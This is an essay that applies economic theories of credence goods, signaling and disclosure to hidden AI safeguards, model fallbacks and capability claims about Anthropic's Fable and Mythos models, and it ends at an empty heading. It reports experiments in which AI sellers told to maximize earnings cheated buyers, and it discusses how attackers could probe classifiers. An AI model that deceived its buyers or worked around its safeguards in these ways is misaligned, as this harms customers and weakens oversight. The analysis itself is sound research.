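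Verifiability failed largely because of the prices sellers chose. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices would give buyers and sellers an average of 3 points each if sellers were honest, which may have seemed fair. But they leave a margin of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, so sellers earn more by undertreating. Sellers set equal margins only about 4% of the time.

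Some sellers were dishonest even when they earned the same 2 points from either treatment, at prices of 4 for the cheap one and 8 for the expensive one. A buyer with a minor problem keeps 6 points after the cheap treatment and only 2 after the expensive one, but sellers supplied the expensive one in 38% of such cases. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer.

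In the example with Fable and Opus, the stronger model has the larger margin, so the provider doesn't gain from undertreatment the way sellers did in the experiment. Verified billing might therefore work better for AI customers who pay per token than it did for the students. The experiment's warning applies more closely to flat subscriptions, where the weaker model is more profitable.

The AI market also has competing sellers whom buyers can recognize. When Dulleck and colleagues added both features, participants achieved 14% of the possible gains without verifiability or liability, 46% with verifiability and 96% with liability. Verifiability helped much more than when buyers and sellers were matched at random, but sellers still undertreated 36% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment. Competition lowered prices, but without verifiability or liability it did not make the market more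 efficient.

### When an AI is the seller

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) repeated the experiment with almost the same payoffs but a single round, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as the seller in some markets. When the buyers were also AI models, all of them traded under liability, but none did under verifiability or without either institution.

With no institution in place, 66% of human buyers approached human sellers, but only 44% to 50% approached AI sellers, depending on what data the AI had received. Under liability, 77% or 78% approached each type of seller. Erlei had told the AI to maximize its earnings, and without liability it always supplied the cheap treatment. Most human sellers were honest, although they had the same financial reason to cheat.

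The table shows each market's total income as a share of the maximum. The total includes the payments to buyers who stayed out, so the figures aren't comparable with those from the 2011 experiment.

| Sellers | Neither institution | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| AI | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |

In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. The market without either institution achieved 52% of its maximum income when buyers couldn't see the objectives and 74% when they could. When the objectives were visible, the share of buyers who chose an AI seller with a selfish objective fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who chose one told to maximize the buyer's and seller's combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%.

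Seeing the AI's objective helped in the experiment because that objective governed the AI's decisions. An AI company can publish a policy on when it switches models, but customers would still need evidence that the company follows it. Erlei's AI set prices and chose treatments, whereas Fable is the product, and Anthropic decides what it costs and when a classifier should act. The experiment supports the general case for liability more than it explains Anthropic's behavior.

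Having AI agents do the buying may not solve the problem. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller. Over 16 rounds, falling prices led most AI buyers to trade, but sellers kept cheating unless the researchers gave the sellers an objective that took account of the buyer's earnings. The buyers focused on low prices and overlooked what the margins revealed about the seller's incentives. Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects.

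### How well the theory fits AI safeguards

In the theory, sellers cheat to make money. Anthropic introduced Fable's fallbacks to prevent misuse, and under its API billing rules they may well reduce its profits, so the profit motive doesn't explain why a biology question goes to Opus. A customer might still worry about hidden switches in general, since a company that can change models unseen for safety could do the same to save money.

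A company's reason for weakening an answer makes little difference to what an honest customer can observe. A vaccine researcher who unknowingly gets a weaker answer has the same problem whether the company wanted to stop a weapon or cut its costs. But the reason does affect which remedy is possible. Liability would require the company to solve every customer's problem, even if the customer wanted to build a weapon, so it can't cover the requests that a safeguard exists to stop. For those requests, the company can still tell customers what it did, which is closer to verifiability than to liability.

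Liability has limits even for requests that the company is willing to answer. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, a working paper by the head of a compliance consultancy, studies firms that use AI to provide expert services and promise to pay if the work fails. To cover a customer's expected loss, the promised payment has to satisfy:

payment ≥ loss / probability of proving the failure

If a mistake costs a customer $100,000 and the customer can prove it half the time, the firm has to promise to pay at least $200,000. The firm must be able to afford that sum, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise. In the 2011 experiment, liability was perfect because the rules made undertreatment impossible. A customer suing over weak advice from an AI model would first have to show that the advice was weak.

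Some buyers can check the result themselves. Bauer excludes work that can be verified mechanically, such as whether a program compiles or a formal proof is valid. A programmer with thorough tests can check whether a function passes them without knowing which model wrote it. This makes the AI's answer closer to an experience good, whose quality the buyer can judge after using it.

For a legal memo or a research plan, the buyer might ask a second AI model to check the first one's work. Bauer warns that the two may share blind spots, and cites research by Goel and colleagues in which AI judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The second model may therefore approve the kind of mistake it would have made itself.

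Checking the result also doesn't show which model produced it. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the expensive treatment always works, so a customer whose problem remains knows that the seller undertreated them. The strongest AI model sometimes fails too. Suppose a company secretly uses a weaker model for 10% of a customer's requests, and that the stronger model fails 20% of the time and the weaker one 40%. When an answer is wrong, the chance that the weaker model wrote it is:

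(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 18%

Even a customer who can recognize every wrong answer would usually be mistaken to blame a switch.

Repeat purchases give customers more evidence about quality, so a business that sends thousands of similar requests can notice when its results get worse. Buyers in the 2011 experiment knew only how sellers had treated them personally, whereas users of AI models also share logs on forums and read benchmark results. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but letting consumers diagnose their own problem did not.

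Reputation still depends on people noticing bad service. Dulleck and colleagues found that reputation had less effect than in earlier experiments on experience goods, and suggest this was because buyers in the earlier experiments always found out when a seller had cheated them. An AI company's reputation likewise suffers more from a fallback that users can see than from a limit they can't. Ratings of Fable's ordinary programming help would also be weak evidence about a safeguard that acts only on certain kinds of AI research.

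Safety is harder to judge from experience than answer quality because, as Sarantinos observes, quality failures eventually surface, while safety failures may never surface. Suppose the chance of a serious misuse incident in a given year is 1% with strong safeguards and 5% with weak ones. A year without an incident is then 99% likely with strong safeguards and 95% likely with weak ones. After such a year, a buyer who initially thought strong and weak safeguards equally likely should be only 51% confident that the safeguards are strong.

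## Capability claims as signals

Buyers who can't judge a model from its answers may still learn something from what its developer does to back up a claim. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such behavior is informative, using job applicants whose ability an employer can't see before hiring them. Signals, in Spence's terms, are visible attributes that applicants can change, such as education but not age. A signal separates able applicants from the rest only if able people can acquire it with less money or effort. If it takes everyone the same money and effort, everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing.

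In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers choose no education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and more productive workers choose *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

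### Two developers

Suppose a strong AI developer and an ordinary one would each gain 10 if buyers believed its model was strong. A demonstration that anyone can check costs the strong developer 4 and the ordinary developer 15, perhaps because the ordinary developer would have to hire experts to do the work in secret. If safeguards make the demonstration uncheckable, either developer can only make a claim, which costs 1.

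| | Strong developer | Ordinary developer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable demonstration, if buyers believe it | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Uncheckable claim, if buyers believe it | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Buyers can trust the demonstration because only the strong developer gives it, but they learn nothing from the uncheckable claim, since both developers make it.

Buyers would soon stop fully believing a capability claim that they can't check. Suppose half of all developers are strong, and being thought 50% likely to be strong is worth 5. Each developer then gains 4 after paying 1 to make the claim. Strong and ordinary developers both keep making it as long as buyers take silence to mean that a model is ordinary. If buyers could check the claim, the strong developer would gain 6 and the ordinary developer would gain nothing. An ordinary developer therefore benefits from safeguards that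 prevent checking, while a strong one has a reason to look for other ways to prove itself.

### Cheap talk and the price of a lie

A claim is cheap talk if making it carries no expense or penalty for the sender, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can still be informative, but only coarsely. The sender reveals a range that contains the truth, and the messages can be more precise when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, full honesty is possible when interests are identical, but messages carry no useful information when interests are completely opposed.

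An AI developer's interests partly align with buyers' if overselling a model brings complaints and cancellations. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1, buyers consider every level equally likely, and they want an accurate estimate. The developer wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from that target. It then has no reason to lie if "ordinary" means below 0.3 and "strong" means above 0.3. Buyers who hear "ordinary" estimate 0.15, and those who hear "strong" estimate 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, midway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. With these figures, any finer set of messages would give some developers a reason to lie. If the developer wanted an estimate 0.25 or more too high, even these two messages would fail, because every developer would choose "strong".

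In practice, lying usually has consequences for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to disclosures that a sender can withhold but not falsify, the case in which economists expect unraveling. In the two-developer example, the ordinary developer stops making the false claim when the chance of exposure times the penalty is more than 9. This requires a penalty above 18 if buyers expose half of all false claims, and above 180 if hidden safeguards cut the chance of exposure to 5%.

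The job applicants in Spence's model rarely look for work, so they have little reason to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies release new models every few months, and a false claim about one can make buyers doubt the next. False statements of fact to customers or investors can also lead to lawsuits. Both penalties require a claim definite enough to be proved false. A company that says its model found a flaw in a named program can be proved wrong, but the judgment that a model is "too dangerous to release" is much harder to disprove.

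### Withholding a model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations got access so that they could repair their software before other developers' models caught up. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

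Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, emphasized how much money Anthropic was giving up by withholding the model. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and Wiblin thought releasing Mythos would probably push it into the hundreds of billions. If so, the decision was costly, which suggests that Anthropic was sincere about the danger.

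But the argument that forgone revenue shows capability is circular, because Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue only if the model was strong. A developer with a weak model loses little by withholding it. This reverses Spence's condition, which requires a signal to cost the stronger party less. Suppose withholding costs the strong developer 6 and the ordinary one 1, and being believed is worth 10 to each. Both withhold, so buyers can't tell them apart. If the strong developer's lost revenue rises to 12, it releases its model and only the ordinary developer withholds. A buyer who hears that a model is too dangerous to sell should then conclude that it is ordinary.

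The usage credits have the same weakness. They cost Anthropic a lot only if partners find the model useful enough to spend them.

Withholding could still separate the two developers if the strong one gains much more from being believed. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies senders who can burn their own money as well as talk. Burning a dollar costs an honest sender and a liar the same, so burning money can be informative only if they have different amounts to gain. A strong developer can sell its model later at a high price, while an ordinary one profits from the deception only until customers try the product. In the example, withholding would work as a signal if the strong developer gained more than 6 from being believed and the ordinary one gained less than 1.

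Anthropic gave buyers some reason to expect such a test when it said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to everyone. It released Fable 5 to the public two months later, but the classifiers kept people from testing the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

Anthropic may also have given up less revenue than Wiblin supposed, because it may not have had enough computers to run such a large model for many more customers. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5. Even for the cheaper Fable, Anthropic planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks at launch and to restore it once it had enough capacity.

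Fable's safeguards also had a downside for Anthropic, which said at launch that they would frustrate some users. Understanding AI judged them almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model. But a fallback hurts the developer most when the main model is much better than the substitute. If Fable had been no better than Opus 4.8, customers whose requests fell back would have suffered only minor annoyance from the notices. Strict safeguards are better evidence that a company fears misuse, or being blamed for it, than of how capable its model is.

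### Hype or a real advance

The dispute over Anthropic's motives began at once and continued after the June release. Willison supported the decision on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate but called the approach "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and, a source told Axios, was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

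In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus treated the release of Fable 5 as proof that the alarm had been a sales technique, which he summed up as "Scare, hype, release." He cited as a precedent GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld as too dangerous in 2019, when several of Anthropic's later founders worked there. The GPT-2 case shows that a company can get attention this way, but not that Mythos Preview was weak. The June release doesn't show that either, because Fable 5 came with classifiers that blocked most of the abilities Anthropic had warned about.

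Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models depends partly on the task. *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* (Newport) notes that it scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark where Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%, and calls this solid incremental progress. These scores also mean that the failure rate fell by about half. The gap was far larger in a test run at Anthropic and described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Given known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

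Both Anthropic and the UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

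In May the UK AISI tested a newer version under the same name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

These results are strong evidence that the model was capable, but weaker evidence that it was unique. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the trend the institute estimated in February, a doubling of cyber capabilities every 4.7 months. In an April interview titled *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier had argued that many smaller models were just as capable. The network simulation is evidence against this view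 for complete attacks. Finding individual flaws is a different skill, and the evidence about it comes mostly from the organizations that used the model.

### What the partners reported

Project Glasswing was informative mainly because Anthropic gave the model to people who could judge it. They would be unlikely to praise a weak model, since their own reputations are at stake, and even less likely to fix hundreds of flaws that didn't exist.

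Mozilla's statement is the most specific. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with Mythos Preview, while a similar effort with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Schneier called 271 an extraordinary number. The comparison isn't controlled, because Mozilla may have spent more time or computing power on the Mythos search, but Opus had already found some of the easier flaws, leaving fewer for Mythos to find.

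The Next Web reports in *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* that Mozilla said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The evidence of unusual ability is therefore the number of flaws and the speed of the search.

Anthropic reported on May 22, 2026, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, that about 50 partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with a false-positive rate that its team considered better than human testers'. But Anthropic chose the partners and decided which of their experiences to include. A partner that found little of interest would also have had less reason to publish.

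In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it about the rest. He also said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's figures suggest that Mythos was at least much better than Opus 4.6, but they don't cover other companies' models.

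### Vulnerabilities that anyone can check

A confirmed vulnerability is close to the checkable demonstration in the two-developer example. A program's maintainers can reproduce the flaw without access to the model that found it, so a safeguard on the public product doesn't stop them. But publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. In April, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been fully patched, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

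Anthropic dealt with this partly by publishing a cryptographic hash of each report on a flaw. After the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes, the company releases the report, and anyone can check it against the hash.

A company could abuse such a system by publishing hashes of a thousand guesses and later revealing only the ten that were right. Under Anthropic's rules in *About this dashboard*, hashes stay in its public ledger permanently, so it can't quietly drop the rest. Anthropic says that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated or listed the hash, so an outsider needs an independent copy of the ledger from that time to prove when a hash first appeared. Even then, the hash can't show that the flaw is real or that a model found it without human help.

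That requires examining the findings. Carlini et al. and Anthropic's May report give the results of early reviews. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, analyzed the ledger nearly five months after the launch. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, covers a batch of reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent the project in November.

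| Who reviewed the findings | What they reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors hired by Anthropic, April | 198 reports | They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% |
| Mostly outside security firms, May | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were high or critical |
| Software maintainers, in Garrity's analysis | Findings with ratings from both Claude and maintainers | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers rated 51.3% that way |
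| curl's maintainers, November | 45 reported vulnerabilities | 41 were real problems, but only 5 were vulnerabilities |

The samples differ, and Stenberg doesn't know which model produced the curl reports, but the model's findings were usually more reliable than its estimates of their severity. The success rate for the curl reports depends heavily on how success is defined, since about 91% identified a real problem and 11% identified a vulnerability. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic had not exaggerated the severity of this batch much, since it rated 44 of the 45 reports as low.

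Anthropic's original claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities is still fairly well supported after these corrections. By May the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. If the 62.4% rate applies to all of them, about 3,900 are that serious, and even at 50% there would be more than 3,000. But this assumes that the reviewed findings are typical of the rest, which outsiders can't yet confirm.

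Garrity found that only 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity took the high number of withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its findings were real. But the withdrawn findings are about 9% of the ledger, which is the share to expect if that claim is true, every withdrawal was a false alarm and no more follow. It is too early to judge the claim, because 2,096 reports are still waiting for a fix. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings where the ledger had 202. Outsiders could notice this discrepancy only because Anthropic had published both.

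Stenberg had judged Mythos more harshly in May, after an earlier scan of curl. He thought the report was good and had barely any false positives, but he saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools, and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". Stenberg recognized that curl was a hard test because those tools had already helped remove many of the easier bugs. His account of the model and Mozilla's can both be accurate.

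### A model at its best

A confirmed flaw shows that a model succeeded at least once, but not how many attempts were made or what they cost. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. Anthropic had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, at a total cost of nearly $20,000, and could not have known in advance which one would succeed.

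If each run has a 0.1% chance of finding that flaw, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, while a customer who tries ten times has a 1% chance. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the customer might well find something else. But a reader who isn't told the number of attempts can't tell whether the model finds the flaw every time or found it once in a thousand tries.

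The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, is an even better demonstration in Spence's sense. An elite researcher could have found Mozilla's flaws, but nobody had proved this conjecture in more than 160 years, so an ordinary developer could not have hired someone to fake the result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that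 an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed the proof. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can repeat the Lean check without an Anthropic account.

The Lean check proves that the theorem is true, but it can't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, how many attempts failed, or how much computing they used. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof is therefore evidence of what a very skilled mathematician and a model could do together with an AI company's resources.

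Most customers have neither the mathematician nor the resources, and their requests pass through safeguards. Fable's classifiers are mostly not meant to cover mathematics, so a mathematician using the public product may get much of the ability behind the proof, if Alpöge's version of Claude was close to the public one. A security researcher who read about the Firefox exploits in April and bought access to Fable 5 in June would have received help with the same work from Opus 4.8 instead. Since October, Anthropic has let qualifying security professionals apply for three levels of access with fewer restrictions, including access to Mythos 5.1, so more of them can now compare the published results with their own.

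## What disclosure would make the claims checkable

Anyone with the right files can check a software flaw or a proof in Lean, but only Anthropic can count how many sessions fell back to another model, so buyers depend on what the company chooses to publish. According to a well-known argument in economics, voluntary disclosure should be enough, because companies with good numbers will publish them and buyers will take silence as bad news.

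### Why silence should be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with closed boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can keep quiet about it, but can't lie, because the buyer will eventually open the box. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller who promises nothing gets the price of an empty box. Even a monopolist therefore does best by revealing the true number, a result economists call unraveling.

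Suppose five AI developers have fallback rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Buyers know these five rates but not which developer has which, and they prefer a low rate. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average from every developer:

(1 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 5 = 15.2%

Any developer with a lower rate gains by publishing it, which changes what buyers should expect from the others:

| Rates still unpublished | What buyers expect from a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
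|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 15.2% | The developers at 1%, 5% and 10% |
| 20%, 40% | 30% | The developer at 20% |
| 40% | 40% | Nobody |

The last developer never publishes its rate, but buyers can work it out.

In their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) find that unraveling often fails in practice. Restaurants, for example, usually kept their hygiene reports to themselves until regulations required disclosure. If unraveling did work, a ban on lying would be enough, and a law forcing companies to disclose would only add costs.

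### Where the argument breaks down

In Grossman's model, buyers can check a seller's claim after the purchase. They can easily check a diamond's weight, but a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers is too vague to check. OpenAI's forecast in February that rerouting would affect "a very small portion of traffic" is also too vague. Anthropic's figure of more than 95% of sessions without a fallback is precise, but customers can't check it.

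Buyers also have to know that something is missing. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a result like Grossman's for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. He points out that the proof assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Someone who has never heard of silent limits won't notice that a system card doesn't mention them.

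Publishing can also have drawbacks for a developer. Suppose they are as bad for the developer as buyers thinking its figure is 12 percentage points worse. The developer whose figure is 20% would then stay silent, because publishing would improve buyers' estimate by only 10 points, from 30% to 20%. For an AI company, the drawbacks include any help the figures give to attackers.

A seller might also lack the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the business. In one, investors are unsure whether a manager knows anything worth reporting, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

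In the example, suppose buyers think there is an even chance that any given developer has never measured its fallback rate. The developers at 1%, 5% and 10% publish if they have measured theirs. Silence could then come from a developer that hasn't measured its rate, whose expected rate is 15.2%, or from one that is hiding 20% or 40%:

(0.5 × 15.2% + 0.2 × 30%) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 19.4%

The 20% developer looks slightly better by staying silent, so unraveling stops there.

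This excuse isn't very convincing for fallbacks, because a company that switches models and bills for each one has the records to count the switches. It is more plausible for false alarms, because counting them requires someone to decide which flagged requests were harmless, and a company might not have done that for every subject.

Fallback rates are also hard to compare because they can be defined in different ways. Suppose users have 1,000 conversations of 20 requests each. In 40 of them, a classifier flags the eleventh request, and Opus answers that request and the rest of the conversation, as happens by default in the Claude apps. The company could report that 4% of conversations had a fallback, that its classifiers flagged 0.2% of requests, or that Opus answered 2% of requests. All three figures are correct and each could be called "the fallback rate", so a developer that reports 0.2%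 would look far better than an identical one that reports 4%.

Fallback rates are also a poor fit for the theory because a low rate isn't always good. The developer with a 1% rate might have very precise classifiers or very weak ones. A programmer and a biosecurity official could disagree about which of the five developers is best, and then it isn't obvious what to infer when a developer doesn't disclose its rate.

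Finally, buyers may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments. One participant chose whether to disclose private information to another, who then acted on what they had learned. The informed participants disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many of the others were not skeptical enough about silence, at least without repeated feedback on how they were doing. The informed participants' beliefs about how the others would act were accurate on average, so they seem to have withheld bad news because they expected the others to be too trusting.

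In the example, suppose some buyers realize that the two silent developers average 30%, while the rest still assume 15.2%. The average estimate rises above 20% only if at least about a third of buyers realize this. If fewer do, the 20% developer does better by staying silent. Buyers might become more skeptical over time if they learned what companies had left out, but AI customers rarely do.

Companies are therefore unlikely to volunteer everything that buyers need. Six disclosures would cover most of it, and Anthropic already makes some of them.

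### The model that answered

The most useful disclosure is the name of the model that produced each answer. Customers can then check the service claim for their own traffic by counting how often they got the model they asked for. Without attestation, they have to trust the company to report the name truthfully, but a false name in millions of records would be a definite lie that an employee or an audit could expose.

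Anthropic's API already names the model and records each attempt. But when a classifier interrupts an answer that is already streaming, the opening message still names the requested model. The substitute's name appears later, in the marker at the switch and in the final usage record. Software that saves only the opening message will attribute Opus's output to Fable.

Customers also can't fully predict which model will be substituted. Anthropic publishes the fallback models it permits for each model, but not the default routing that chooses one for each kind of refusal. A business that needs to know in advance can name its own substitutes. Even then, the API returns the original refusal if the substitute is overloaded, so the measured fallback rate may vary with load.

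An attacker who sees the substitute's name learns that a classifier fired. This helps automated attacks, as Anthropic argued when it defended its original silent limit. But a refusal gives the same information, so naming the substitute reveals little more than a visible safeguard already does.

### The reason for a refusal

If refusals include a machine-readable reason, outsiders can check which subjects a safeguard covers and how often it blocks harmless work. A tester can send a few hundred ordinary biology questions and count the refusals marked "bio". The UK AISI's Inspect tool automatically saves the category of each refusal, or all the categories when a request triggers several classifiers.

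Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written for the launch, listed three categories of refusal: cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. AI development was missing because the silent limit produced no refusals to label. Anthropic has since added categories for AI development and other harms. Some refusals still have no category, and developers are told to treat that as permanent. A tester can count these refusals but can't tell what caused them.

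An attacker can also use the category to learn which classifier to work on. Keeping the categories broad or charging for each attempt could limit this. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before the model produced any output. It now charges for them in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

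People who test the classifiers for legitimate reasons also pay the charge. Anthropic limits it to categories where it measures few false positives, so most customers don't pay for mistaken refusals. But a researcher who wants to verify that those categories have few false positives must pay for every refusal the test triggers. Free or refunded test requests for registered researchers would solve this without making attacks cheaper.

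### Rates by subject

Fallback rates by subject would let customers judge the service before they buy it, whereas an overall rate is of little use to a biologist. False-alarm rates by subject would also let customers check a company's claims about how precise its safeguards are.

Companies' current disclosures are mostly qualitative. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity and fallbacks on "a large fraction" of dual-use biology questions. It gives no figures for either, or for the false-positive rates it calls its lowest.

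A usable figure would specify four things:

- **The unit.** Requests, conversations and completed tasks give different rates, as in the example of the 1,000 conversations.
- **The product.** The apps switch models by default, while the API refuses.
- **The period.** An update to a classifier can make an old rate meaningless.
- **The rule for false alarms.** Readers need to know whether a flag on a harmless dual-use question counts as correct.

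Suppose a company reports that its classifier wrongly flags 5% of undergraduate biology questions. Outsiders could test that figure by sending 200 such questions. If it is right, they should see about 10 flags, usually between 4 and 16. If they see 30, either the figure is wrong or the company's own questions were less likely to trigger the classifier. The company could help settle which by publishing a sample of its questions, but it would have to keep the rest private to avoid accusations of tuning the classifier to a known test.

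Companies can also game a published rate. Dranove and Jin describe how report cards on hospitals' results can encourage doctors to avoid the sickest patients. An AI company could lower its fallback rate by refusing requests outright, or by discouraging biologists from using the model at all. Publishing refusals next to fallbacks prevents the first, and publishing separate rates for each subject makes the second easier to spot.

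Broad flag rates reveal little to an attacker, but very detailed ones could be dangerous. For example, a table showing that a classifier flags 60% of questions about one laboratory method and 3% of questions about a similar one would show an attacker which questions usually get through.

### Scores with and without safeguards

When a company publishes a benchmark score with safeguards on, any customer can try to reproduce it. A second score with safeguards off shows what the underlying model can do. Customers can't reproduce that one, but if their result matches the first score, they have some reason to trust that the company ran the test properly. The company should also publish the share of flagged tasks alongside both scores, so that readers can work out how much of the difference between them comes from the fallback.

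Anthropic's June summary gave both restricted and unrestricted scores for only four benchmarks, all in programming or computer use. Paired scores would have been most informative in biology. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved organizations access to its most capable models for internal research. Some biologists may therefore be able to compare restricted and unrestricted results themselves.

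Companies may already have much of the data for safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that developers test safeguards both individually and together. Combined tests can reveal problems that appear only when the components interact, and separate tests show which component is weak. SecureBio, for example, discovered that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing certain requests, a weakness that the combined system concealed.

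A company can still choose which benchmarks to publish. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader of a launch announcement with ten benchmarks should therefore assume the omitted results are no better than the weakest of the ten. If the company committed to a list of benchmarks before testing, readers would not need to make this assumption.

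The totals give attackers some idea of what they would gain by breaking the safeguards, but companies already advertise that. Results for each task are more sensitive, since attackers could use them to find dangerous tasks that the classifiers missed.

### Dated safeguard versions

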